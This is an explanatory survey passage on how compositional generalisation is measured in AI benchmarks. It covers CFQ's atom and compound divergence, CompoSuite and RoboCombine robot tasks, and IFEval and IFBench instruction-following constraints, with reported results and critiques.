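The routing tests distinguished only between combinations that were in the training set and those that were not, without measuring how new the unseen ones were. For example, open routes with a duration limit can count as unseen even though the limit hardly changes the problem. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced this yes-or-no distinction with a number that measures how different the combinations are. To demonstrate the measure, they built Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a dataset of 239,357 questions, mostly about films. CFQ combines grammar rules instead of constraints, but the measure suits any benchmark whose generator records the building blocks used in each task.

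In CFQ, a model translates an English question into a query in SPARQL, a database language, that would find the answer in Freebase, a large public collection of facts. Placeholders such as M0 replace the names of people and films, so the model does not have to learn those names. The model's query counts as correct only if it matches the reference query exactly.

### Atoms and compounds

Keysers and colleagues call the building blocks atoms and their combinations compounds. In their example, a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and is tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The atoms are the two question patterns, the two verbs and the three names. Every atom in the test also occurs in training, but "who" with "produced" is a new compound.

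A good test of generalisation to new combinations should follow two principles:

1. The atoms are as similarly distributed as possible in the training and test sets, and no atom appears only in the test.
2. The compounds are distributed as differently as possible.

Without the first principle, a model could fail simply because it had never met a word, or had met it too rarely.

### The two divergences

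Both measures use the Chernoff coefficient, which compares two lists of frequencies:

C(α) = Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1 − α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k among all the items in the training set, and qₖ is its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives the divergence:

atom divergence = 1 − C(0.5), calculated over atoms

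compound divergence = 1 − C(0.1), calculated over compounds

An exponent of 0.5 weights the training and test sets equally and penalises any mismatch in frequency, which suits atoms because their frequencies should match. For compounds, whether they appear in training at all matters more than how often, so the exponent is 0.1. If an item is ten times rarer in training than in the test set, its term in the sum shrinks to 32% of its full value with an exponent of 0.5, but only to 79% with 0.1. If the item is absent from training, its term is zero with either exponent.

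We can calculate both divergences for the four film questions by hand. Each of the seven atoms makes up 1/7 of the atoms in both sets, so C(0.5) = 7 × 1/7 = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. For simplicity, we count every pair of atoms that share a question as a compound. Each set has nine pairs, all equally frequent, and four of them occur in both sets: "who" with Inception, "did" with Nolan, "did" with Goldfinger, and Nolan with Goldfinger. C(0.1) is therefore 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, and the compound divergence is 5/9, or 0.56. The next table compares this split with two other ways to split the same questions.

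| Training questions | Test questions | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who directed" and "Did … produce" | "Who produced" and "Did … direct" | 0 | 0.56 |
| The two with "direct" | The two with "produce" | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| The two with "who" | The two with "did" | 0.71 | 1 |

The last split has the highest compound divergence but is the worst test, because the model would have to answer "did" questions without having seen one in training. The second split has the same compound divergence as the first, but the verb "produce" never occurs in its training set.

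In the real dataset, the atoms are the rules that generated a question, and the compounds are groups of linked rules of various sizes. Small groups often occur inside larger ones, so Keysers and colleagues weight the compounds to avoid double counting. A compound that always occurs inside the same larger compound has a weight of zero. If it occurs there in only 60% of cases, its weight is 0.4.

### Generating and splitting the questions

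CFQ has 443 rules of four kinds. The 211 grammar rules produce English phrases along with a formal representation of their meaning. Then 17 inference rules transform that representation, and another 21 turn the result into a SPARQL query. The remaining 194 supply facts, such as which database property corresponds to directing a film. The generator applies rules at random and records each one, so every question comes with its query and a full list of its atoms and compounds.

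Random generation produces far too many questions, and it repeats common rule combinations much more often than rare ones. Keysers and colleagues therefore select a subset by repeatedly adding the question that most increases the variety of rule combinations. They measure variety by entropy, which is highest when all combinations are equally frequent. They also assign each question a complexity level, equal to its number of rule applications. They start with the simplest questions and cap the number at each level to keep the levels about equally common. A level 10 question asks what Commerzbank acquired, while a level 50 question asks whether a screenwriter's parent wrote, directed, edited and executive produced five named films.

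The generator also runs each query on Freebase to find names that fit, and discards the question if there are none. This filters out implausible combinations, much as the routing generators discard problems with no solution, but how well this works depends on the quality of the database. Freebase lists 502 people or characters as both the spouse and the parent of someone, so a few questions ask about a person's "spouse and parent".

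To split the dataset, an algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to them in turn, choosing each to keep the two divergences close to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. For the hardest splits, the algorithm aims for the highest possible compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at 0.02 or below. Keysers and colleagues made three of these maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, each with 95,743 training questions and 11,968 test questions. The table compares them with older ways of splitting the same data.

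| What is different about the test questions | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| New question patterns | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| New query patterns | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Longer questions | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Longer queries | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| Compounds as different as possible (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694 to 0.713 |

The second and third rows show that holding out whole combinations may not make a benchmark's test set very different from its training set. None of the question patterns in the second row's test set occurs in training, yet by this measure the split is almost the same as a random one, because the new patterns consist of smaller compounds that training already contains in similar proportions.

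### The results of 2019

Keysers and colleagues trained three standard neural networks of the time from scratch. They tuned the settings on a random split to avoid favouring the new combinations. They also applied their method to SCAN, a simpler dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. In SCAN, a model translates commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into a sequence of actions. The dataset needs only 38 rules. The table shows average accuracy.

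| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

One of the questions that all three networks got wrong was whether a male film director edited and directed two films, M0 and M1. The training set included 1,432 questions of this type with two joined verbs and 909 with two joined names, but none with both. In the paper's example, the network's query left out the requirement that the director edited the second film. Missing clauses were the most common type of error.

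The researchers also made splits with intermediate compound divergences, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits (R²). The difference in length between training and test examples explained only 11% to 22%, although these networks were known to struggle with longer inputs.

### More data and more rules

Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, tested whether more training data would solve the problem. They generated versions of CFQ with up to 41 times as many questions and trained Transformers on up to nearly 900,000 of them. Even at the largest sizes, a compound divergence of just 0.2 led to about ten times as many errors as a random split. But at high divergences, more data kept reducing errors after they had levelled off on random splits. The network size and number of training steps stayed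 fixed, so these results don't show what a larger network could have done.

Tsarkov and colleagues also enlarged the grammar, this time testing on random splits. Going from 412 rules to 799 roughly tripled the error rate at which the network levelled off. The kind of rule mattered more than the number. Adding about 15 grammar rules for new sentence structures caused considerably more errors than adding nearly 190 rules for new words and database terms, even though the new words allowed many more questions.

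### What compound divergence leaves out

Splits with almost the same compound divergence can differ widely in difficulty. Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* that the Universal Transformer's 18.9% is an average of 37.4%, 8.1% and 11.3% on the three MCD splits. The high R² is compatible with these differences because accuracy varies much more across the full range of divergence, from 98% at zero to below 20% at the maximum.

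Goodwin and colleagues gave the same questions to a program that analyses their grammar but does not write a query. It analysed 96.6% correctly on the first MCD split, 71.4% on the second and 56.8% on the third. The splits contained similar numbers of new constructions, of similar complexity. Fewer than seven constructions seemed to cause most of the difficulty, and an average over thousands of compounds does not show which ones.

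The query language also adds difficulty. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) collects results in which the average accuracy of T5-3B, a Google language model, rose from 49.5% to 83.9% when it wrote a simplified form of SPARQL. The questions and splits were the same, so a large part of the original failure came from the query language rather than from combining familiar elements in the question.

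A more basic objection comes from *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), where accuracy rises with compound divergence, the opposite of the result on CFQ. Across one group of 24 datasets, the correlation was 0.94. Both rose because the training sets became more varied, which made them more useful but less like the test set. Divergence can rise even when the test contains no new compounds. If a training set contains every compound in the test but spreads its examples evenly over ten times as many compounds, the divergence is 1 − 10^(−0.1), or 0.21, while set difference coverage, described in the section on covering arrays, is 0. The paper calls compound divergence "too vague" to serve as a general method for assessing splits. It is more informative when, as in CFQ, all the splits come from the same pool of questions and have training sets of equal size.

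*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) grades splits differently, by grouping equivalent sequences of operations and varying how many groups the training and test sets share. It separately varies how well training covers the individual operations. Grouping equivalent combinations would also address the near-duplicates among the 16 routing variants.

### From generated questions to natural language

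The original method needs a record of the rules used to generate each example, and questions written by people have none. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, solve this by defining atoms and compounds from the database query alone, which has a known structure. For a question about the longest river, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. An algorithm starts from a random split and swaps examples between the training and test sets as long as this increases compound divergence. The rule for atoms is looser than in CFQ, because each atom only has to appear once in training. A model could therefore fail on one of these splits because an atom was rare in training rather than because the combination was new.

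Several specialised systems had already reached 100% on SCAN's tests, which use a small artificial language. But Shaw and colleagues found that results on SCAN did not correlate well with results on questions written by people.

Divergence values are not comparable between datasets either. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) applies the method to translations of European Parliament debates, with words as the atoms. A random split with 3,000 test sentences has a compound divergence of 0.60 and an atom divergence of 0.28. With 30,000 test sentences, these fall to 0.52 and 0.13. Natural text has so many rare words and phrases that any two samples differ considerably, so a compound divergence of 0.6 means something quite different there than in CFQ.

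### Language models on CFQ

Accuracy on the MCD splits has risen greatly since 2019, as this table of averages over the three splits shows.

| System | Year of result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer, trained from scratch | 2019 | 18.9% |
| T5-3B | 2021 | 49.5% |
| T5-3B with simplified queries | 2021 | 83.9% |
| LeAR, a specialised network | 2021 | 90.9% |
| Codex with decomposed questions | 2022 | 95.0% |
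| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 2026 | 78.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning | 2026 | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 2026 | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning | 2026 | 83.9% |

The best result comes from Drozdov and colleagues, who used OpenAI's Codex without training it further. Codex first breaks a question into simpler ones, following worked examples that the researchers wrote. A program then selects 4 to 35 translated questions from a pool of 1,000 taken from the training set, so that together they illustrate as many parts of the new question as possible. Finally, Codex translates the simpler questions in order of difficulty, with its earlier answers included in the prompt, ending with the full question.

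The method contributes a good deal to this result. On a sample of 500 questions from the first MCD split, Codex reached 94.4% with this method but 80.8% when it saw only example questions with their queries. The worked examples show Codex how to break a question into parts, which is much of what the benchmark is supposed to test. The 95.0% is therefore a score for the whole system, just as ARS's score on RoutBench depended on its database of constraints.

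The results for Qwen and Llama are the most recent, but these are small models from 2024. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, first trained them to imitate correct queries, then used reinforcement learning to reward complete answers that the models generated. When the models trained only by imitation got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced one from training. This error was less common after reinforcement learning. A reward that gave partial credit for the right atoms and the right structure worked only slightly better than a right-or-wrong reward, with averages of 83.9% and 83.1% for Llama.

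How a model is used can matter more than when it was made. On SCAN's test of longer sequences, Llama solved 11.9% with fine-tuning and at most 23.4% with reinforcement learning. Drozdov and colleagues cite a 2022 score of 99.7% on SCAN for a simpler version of their prompting method, which used only 14 translated examples. CFQ scores had already reached 95% four years ago, so the best models of late 2026 probably have little left to gain on it.

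### When the training data are unknown

Keysers and colleagues trained their 2019 networks from scratch, so they knew exactly which combinations the networks had seen. As with RoutBench, outsiders usually cannot know this about a language model. Anyone can download CFQ, including the 11,968 test questions of the first MCD split and their queries, from Hugging Face's *Compositional Freebase Questions* page. Even a model that has never seen the dataset has certainly seen phrases like "edited and directed" in ordinary English, so only the translation of such phrases into CFQ's queries might be new to it.

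Drozdov and colleagues doubt that Codex memorised the answers, because it did worse with plain examples than with their method. They add that the simpler questions it translates as intermediate steps were certainly not in its training data. This is a reasonable argument against word-for-word recall, especially since they had replaced the database's codes with readable names. But Codex could still have learned from similar combinations elsewhere.

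Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, tried to measure how much such exposure helps. They used COGS, a dataset in which certain words appear in only one role in training. For example, "hedgehog" is always part of a subject in training and part of an object in the test. T5's original training text surely contained "hedgehog" in both roles, so Kim and colleagues replaced these words with invented ones, such as "bahufowu", after checking that the invented words did not occur in that text. Accuracy fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%.

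They conclude that earlier results had overestimated the ability to generalise, but another of their tests suggests a different explanation for this drop. Accuracy was 70% to 78% when the invented words stayed in their familiar role and 74% to 80% when they appeared in a new one. T5 therefore seems to have had trouble with the strange words themselves rather than with using them in a new role.

In a second experiment, the replacements were new symbols added to T5's vocabulary. With the best of three ways to set them up, accuracy was 79% in the familiar role and only 37% in the new one, so here the new role clearly caused difficulty. However, a small T5 without pretraining reached 87% in the new role, compared with 33% for the pretrained version. Pretraining apparently made new symbols harder to use, so this experiment also fails to isolate the benefit of having seen the words before. *The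 Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms that replacing words greatly lowers the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models trained from scratch. That fits both explanations, since every word is new to an untrained model.

A held-out split can still be useful for a pretrained model, but a high score alone does not show that the model can handle combinations it has never seen. The split controls what the model sees during fine-tuning or in its prompt, so comparing two methods on the same model remains fair. Fu and Liu's gain from reinforcement learning is an example, because both scores come from the same pretrained model. A low score is also informative, since the model failed even though it may have seen similar material. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024), which cannot rule out earlier exposure, makes this argument about models that did much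 worse on new combinations than on a random split.

Researchers can test that directly if they know the training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* does so for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, by selecting test images with combinations of objects that never occurred together in training. Without the full data, a similar public collection can serve as a substitute. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues used COCO, a set of captioned images, to check a benchmark that asks models to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Only 1.2% of the test examples had no pairing of an attribute with an object that also appears in COCO. Correct captions also overlapped with COCO almost twice as often as wrong ones (79.8% against 41.8%),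 so a model could often succeed by picking the more familiar caption. When Peng and colleagues kept only the examples where this shortcut does not work, the ranking of the models changed.

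## CompoSuite: 256 robot tasks and different ways to hold some out

CompoSuite, a 2022 benchmark, has 256 tasks in which a simulated robot arm must move an object to a goal, usually past an obstacle. It is meant for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers can train the robot's controller from scratch, so they know it had not seen any of the tasks before training began.

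### The grid of tasks

Every task uses one element from each column of this table.

| Arm | Object | Obstacle | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIWA | Box | None | Pick up the object and place it in a bin |
| Jaco | Hollow box | Wall in front of the object | Push the object into a bin |
| Panda | Plate | Doorway in front of the object | Drop the object into a trash can |
| Gen3 | Dumbbell | Wall in front of the goal | Put the object on a shelf |

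In one task, the IIWA arm has to reach around a wall, pick up a dumbbell and place it in a bin. The arms differ in size and in how their joints move, so a controller for one does not work on another.

Four choices in each of four columns give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 tasks. Every robot task needs an arm, an object and an objective. Only the obstacle can be missing, and "none" counts as one of the four obstacle choices. With constraints, any type may be absent, so four types in four versions each would give 5⁴ − 1 = 624 variants.

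Every CompoSuite task has four elements, which avoids a complication in several of the routing tests, where held-out tasks have more elements than the training tasks. However, no task tests an element by itself. If an agent fails to put a plate on a shelf with the Panda arm, researchers can only look for the cause by comparing that task with others that differ in one element.

CompoSuite also makes most elements affect the solution, much like binding constraints. A push task ends if the arm lifts the object, because otherwise an agent could pass by picking it up. In tasks with an obstacle, the object starts where the arm has to go around the obstacle. The exception is the "none" obstacle option, since an arm that can avoid a wall should also manage without one.

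The agent receives the positions of the object, obstacle and goal, but not their shapes. The wall and the doorway in front of the object stand in the same place but block opposite areas, so the agent needs a label to tell them apart. The label has 16 yes-or-no entries, one per element. In a zero-shot test, it identifies the familiar elements that make up the new task.

### What each split tests

Researchers have held out CompoSuite tasks in several ways. The last column of this table follows from the structure of the grid.

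| Training tasks | Number | Test tasks | What is new in a test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large random sample | 224 | 32 | Almost always just the full set of four elements |
| Small random sample | 56 | 200 | The full set and, on average, about half of its groups of three |
| Half of the tasks with one chosen element | 32 | 32 | The combination of the other three elements |
| One task with a chosen element, 55 without it | 56 | 63 | One to three pairs that include the chosen element |
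| All tasks except those with a chosen pair | 240 | 16 | The chosen pair |

The large random sample is the easiest test. Every task has 12 neighbours that differ from it in one element. On average, the large sample includes 10 or 11 of a test task's neighbours, and the small sample includes only 2 or 3.

A much harder split allows only one training task with a chosen element. If that element is the IIWA arm, the agent trains on the arm with just one object, obstacle and objective. The split then tests whether the agent can use the arm in the other 63 IIWA tasks, 27 of which differ from the training task in all three.

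Schmied, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Recurrent Action Model*, instead hold out every CompoSuite task that combines the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object. That pair can occur with any of four objects and four objectives, so they hold out 4 × 4 = 16 tasks. They train one network on 432 tasks from six collections, including the other 240 from CompoSuite. Training still includes 48 tasks with the Panda arm and 48 with that wall, but none with both.

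This split has a two-way set difference coverage (described in the section on covering arrays) of only 0.03, which makes it look almost trivial. The value is low because only one of the 33 different pairs in the 16 test tasks is new. Compound divergence would give that pair more weight, since it occurs in every test task.

### The first results, from 2022

The CompoSuite paper compared three kinds of agent, each with 10 million steps of practice per training task. Single-task agents each learned one task and succeeded about 40% of the time. The multi-task agent used one network for all tasks. The compositional agent had 16 small networks, one per element, and used the task label to connect the four that each task needed. The table shows how often the multi-task and compositional agents succeeded on held-out tasks.

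| Training tasks | Multi-task agent | Compositional agent |
|---|---|---|
| 224 at random | 41% | 88% |
| 56 at random | 18% | 8% |
| 32 of the 64 with the IIWA arm | 49% | 12% |
| 32 of the 64 with pick-and-place | 22% | 40% |
| 32 of the 64 without an obstacle | 18% | 9% |
| 32 of the 64 with the hollow box | 13% | 12% |
| One with pick-and-place, 55 without | 9% | 1% |
| One with the IIWA arm, 55 without | 0% | 0% |

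The compositional agent was far better with 224 training tasks and worse with 56. Each of its small networks is trained only on the tasks that include its own element, about 56 of the 224 or 14 of the 56. Building the right decomposition into an agent was therefore not enough without a wide range of combinations to learn from.

Generalising across robot arms seems especially hard. With 32 training tasks, the multi-task agent reached 49% when every task used the same arm, but no more than 22% when the arm varied.

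The multi-task agent probably did not succeed on new tasks simply by treating each one like the most similar task it knew. The designers took the training tasks that differed from the test task in one element, and measured how well the best of their learned behaviours worked on the test task. This measure explained only 19% of the variation in the multi-task agent's success and 3% in the compositional agent's.

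### Learning from recordings

Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a million steps of each task at each of four skill levels. Other researchers can train agents on these recordings and need the simulator only for testing. The table shows success rates for agents that learned by imitation, with either an ordinary network or the compositional design from 2022.

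| Recordings used for training | Ordinary, trained tasks | Ordinary, held-out tasks | Compositional, trained tasks | Compositional, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 tasks, expert | 87% | 73% | 97% | 88% |
| 224 tasks, medium skill | 24% | 21% | 28% | 22% |
| One IIWA task and 55 others, expert | 95% | 2% | 98% | 11% |
| One pick-and-place task and 55 others, expert | 88% | 6% | 97% | 13% |
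| One hollow-box task and 55 others, expert | 92% | 8% | 97% | 25% |
| One task with a wall in front of the object and 55 others, expert | 88% | 2% | 99% | 10% |

The medium recordings come from an agent that succeeded only 30% of the time, which limits what imitation can achieve. A compositional agent that also learned from the recorded rewards did better, succeeding 47% of the time on trained tasks and 38% on held-out ones.

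Hussing and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot extract the structure of the tasks well enough to generalise. Their results with a single example of an element support this, but the 88% success rate on randomly held-out tasks does not. The single-example split also has only 56 training tasks, while the random split has 224. In the 2022 experiments, cutting a random sample from 224 tasks to 56 lowered the compositional agent's success from 88% to 8%, so the size of the training set could explain much of the drop here too. Imitating experts on 56 random tasks would help separate the effect of training-set size from the effect of having only one example of an element.

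### Generating practice data for unseen tasks

Recording an expert on every new combination is expensive, so Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, generate artificial recordings instead. They use the 64 tasks with the IIWA arm, train on expert recordings of 14 and test on 32 of the other 50. Each round has four steps:

1. A generator learns to produce steps like those in the recordings. Each step consists of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that follows.
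2. The generator produces about a million artificial steps for each unseen task.
3. A separate controller for each task learns from these steps.
4. The controller tries its task in the simulator. If its success rate exceeds a threshold, initially 80%, the artificial data for that task join the generator's training set.

The generator has separate input and output layers for each element and learns how the elements affect one another, which the 2022 design fixed in advance. An agent with similar learned connections, trained directly on the 14 tasks, succeeded on held-out tasks about twice as often as the 2022 design.

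After four rounds, the average success rate on the 32 test tasks was 55%, up 22 percentage points from the first round. A generator with no compositional structure gained 17 points but started lower. Pham and colleagues also report that their method "solved" nearly all the test tasks, but a task needs only one success to count as solved.

The 55% is not a zero-shot result in the usual sense, because the controllers try the test tasks in every round and the outcomes determine which artificial data the generator learns from. Training uses no expert recordings of those tasks. The reported score also uses the best controller found so far for each task, which favours lucky trials. Average success within each round rose too, so choosing the best controllers does not explain the whole gain.

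The method still makes good use of a few trials. Pham and colleagues count 20,000 steps per task for their method. A standard algorithm almost never succeeded, even with the same 14 sets of recordings and 100,000 steps of practice on each test task. Their figure assumes one check of ten attempts per round, but they also describe checking each controller every 5,000 training updates, which would take more steps.

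Even poor artificial data can be a useful starting point. On two of the hardest tasks, controllers trained on the artificial data succeeded only 8% and 12% of the time. With further training in the simulator, agents that started from this data reached 80% to 100% success within 500,000 steps, while agents that started without it had no success after five million.

Using only the IIWA arm avoids the need to generalise across arms, so Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with 56 of all 256 tasks, about the same share as before. The compositional generator still did better than the non-compositional one, but by a slightly smaller margin. They suggest that the larger number of training combinations helped the non-compositional generator.

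### RoboCombine: putting skills in order

CompoSuite's four elements apply throughout a task, but many everyday jobs consist of one skill after another, such as opening a drawer, putting something inside and closing it. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces RoboCombine, a benchmark for such sequences. It tests models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The models train on 50 single skills, such as placing a container on a plate or turning a switch. They then attempt 19 pairs of skills in a set order, 20 times each, without having trained on any sequence.

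With 50 skills, counting the two orders of each pair separately doubles the number of possible pairs from 1,225 to 2,450, though many would make no sense in the same scene. RoboCombine uses each pair in only one order, so its results can't show whether reversing the order makes a task easier or harder.

The handoff between skills adds another difficulty. In CompoSuite, every attempt starts with the arm in a fixed position and the object in a bin. In a sequence, the second skill starts wherever the first one ended, perhaps with the arm stretched across the table and some objects already moved. The models learned each skill from a standard starting position, so they may never have trained in such situations. Scores are also harder to compare, because two models that finish the first skill differently start the second under different conditions.

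Zhang and colleagues tested each model in three ways. In the first, the model received the whole instruction at once. In the other two, it received one skill at a time in the right order, and either a learned program or the simulator triggered the switch to the next skill. This table shows how often each model completed both skills in order, next to its average on single skills.

| Model | Single skills | Whole instruction | One at a time, learned switch | One at a time, simulator's switch |
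|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7% | 10.0% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| FastWAM | 91.9% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

If the skills did not affect each other, two skills at Motus's average rate would both succeed about 79% of the time. The actual figure was below 20%, even when the model didn't have to work out the order or the timing. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that practising skills separately was not enough for language models to learn to combine them.

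The result also depends on which skills are combined. Motus turns a switch 84% of the time when that is the only skill tested. When the simulator handled the change between skills, Motus placed bread in a basket and then turned the switch in 7 of 20 attempts. It failed in all 60 attempts where the first skill was placing a container, a fan or a phone.

To study the handoff, Zhang and colleagues tried three changes to a model trained on single skills. The first randomly varied the starting positions in training. The second moved the arm back to its standard position between skills. The third, Pose Robust Task Initialization (PRTI), added training on single skills starting from positions found near the end of other successful attempts. The first results column below is calculated from the other two.

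| Method | First skill succeeds | Second succeeds after the first | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Random starting positions | 34% | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| Arm reset between skills | 32% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| PRTI | 46% | 39.9% | 18.2% |

Resetting the arm made the second skill four times as likely to succeed, which is strong evidence that an unfamiliar starting position causes many of the failures. PRTI helped more without a reset. But without PRTI, the first skill succeeded in only 35% of attempts, so even a perfect handoff could not have raised the overall success rate above that. One possible reason for the first skill's low success rate is that the scene also contains the objects for the second skill.

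Training on complete sequences did not solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, a model trained on some sequences succeeded on 40.0% of attempts at those sequences, 15.0% at new sequences that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% at sequences with no such overlap.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real two-armed robot. They used 16 skills and 13 sequences of two to five steps, with five attempts at each sequence. They scored progress from 0 to 1 with partial credit, so a robot that completed only the first of two steps got at least 0.5. On the four sequences with no overlap, a model trained on complete sequences averaged 0.05, compared with 0.18 without that training. Giving the robot one skill at a time, with a learned switch, raised the average to 0.77. Over all 13 sequences, PRTI raised the average from 0.75 to 0.80 when the switches came at the right moment,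 a much smaller gain than in simulation.

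## IFEval and IFBench: holding out whole constraint types

Most of the benchmarks covered so far test new combinations of familiar components. IFBench, a 2025 benchmark for language models, also tests constraint types that its designers kept out of their training data. A model can attempt an unfamiliar type because the prompt states the rule in words, for example that every word must have a prime number of letters. IFBench responds to an older benchmark, IFEval, whose constraints had become too familiar.

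### IFEval's 25 types

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, including word limits, required keywords, a ban on commas and answers entirely in lower case. It leaves out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because people could disagree about whether an answer complies.

Each of IFEval's 541 prompts adds one to three of these constraints to an ordinary request. For example, one prompt combines a question about who built the first artificial ice rink with a requirement that the answer be under 487 words. There are 25 + 300 + 2,300 = 2,625 ways to choose one to three types from 25, so the prompts cover at most about a fifth of the possible combinations.

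Zhou and colleagues made the prompts in four steps. A program added random constraints to a request, and a language model then identified illogical prompts for removal, such as one asking for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, which is possible but absurd. A language model also rephrased the prompts so that a good score would not depend on one wording. Finally, the researchers checked and edited every prompt by hand.

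The verifier has a strict and a loose version. The strict one can reject an answer that ends with the required phrase but puts it in bold. The loose one also checks the answer after removing its formatting marks, first line, last line, or any combination of these, and accepts it if any version passes. This can let through answers that break a constraint, because removing a line may bring an overlong answer under its word limit. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts by the strict standard and 79.3% by the loose one.

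By mid-2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed a top score of 95.0%, for Qwen3.5-27B. Some developers had trained directly on IFEval's constraint types. The technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes adding them to artificial requests to make training data.

### IFBench's 58 types

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (July 2025). They collected some from users of language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting, copying and formatting. The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, but were not in its public release. People checked that each constraint suited its request.

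IFBench has 300 prompts according to its paper, though some later reports, including Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), give 294. Each prompt has only one or two constraints, so IFBench mainly tests new constraint types rather than large combinations. Eleven of the 58 types are complete tasks with fixed wording, such as listing the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order, so a model could memorise their answers.

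Pyatkin and colleagues also released IFTrain, a set of 29 constraint types for training. They describe these as distinct from the test types, but some test types closely resemble ones in IFTrain or IFEval.

| Test type in IFBench | Similar type available for training |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same rule (IFTrain) |
| Include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters | Include a palindrome (IFTrain) |
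| Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times | Use two keywords once and twice (IFTrain) |
| Copy part of the request, located by counting words | Copy part of the request, located by counting characters (IFTrain) |
| Use no word more than a few times | Use no word more than once (IFTrain) |
| Choose one of the given options, without explanation | Choose one of the given options (IFEval) |

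These are familiar types, mostly in new versions, so they are not really held out. Most of the others have no close counterpart among the familiar types. For example, one requires alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, and another requires two statements for every question.

### Are the new types unfamiliar or just harder?

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, report both scores for the same models.

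| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8% | 39.5% | 48.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.3% | 36.1% | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.1% | 34.7% | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.4% | 29.9% | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 26.2% | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.2% | 23.8% | 47.4 |

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to overfitting, meaning that models have learned IFEval's 25 types without learning to follow constraints in general. But they also chose challenging constraints for IFBench, so the new types are harder as well as less familiar. The difference between the two scores cannot show which matters more.

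GPT-4's original result suggests that difficulty matters more. Zhou and colleagues collected its answers in the same month that they published IFEval, so it could not have trained on the benchmark, yet it scored 76.9%. GPT-4.1, a much newer model, scored about half that (39.5%) on IFBench, which also came out too late for the model to have trained on it. GPT-4's training data surely included word limits and bullet points, but familiarity with everyday requests is different from overfitting to a benchmark.

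Scores also vary widely within IFBench. Before any training on these constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues' most-used model, which has 8 billion parameters, followed 45.3% of counting constraints but only 7.0% of word-level ones. Both categories contain only new constraint types, so newness alone does not explain the difference.

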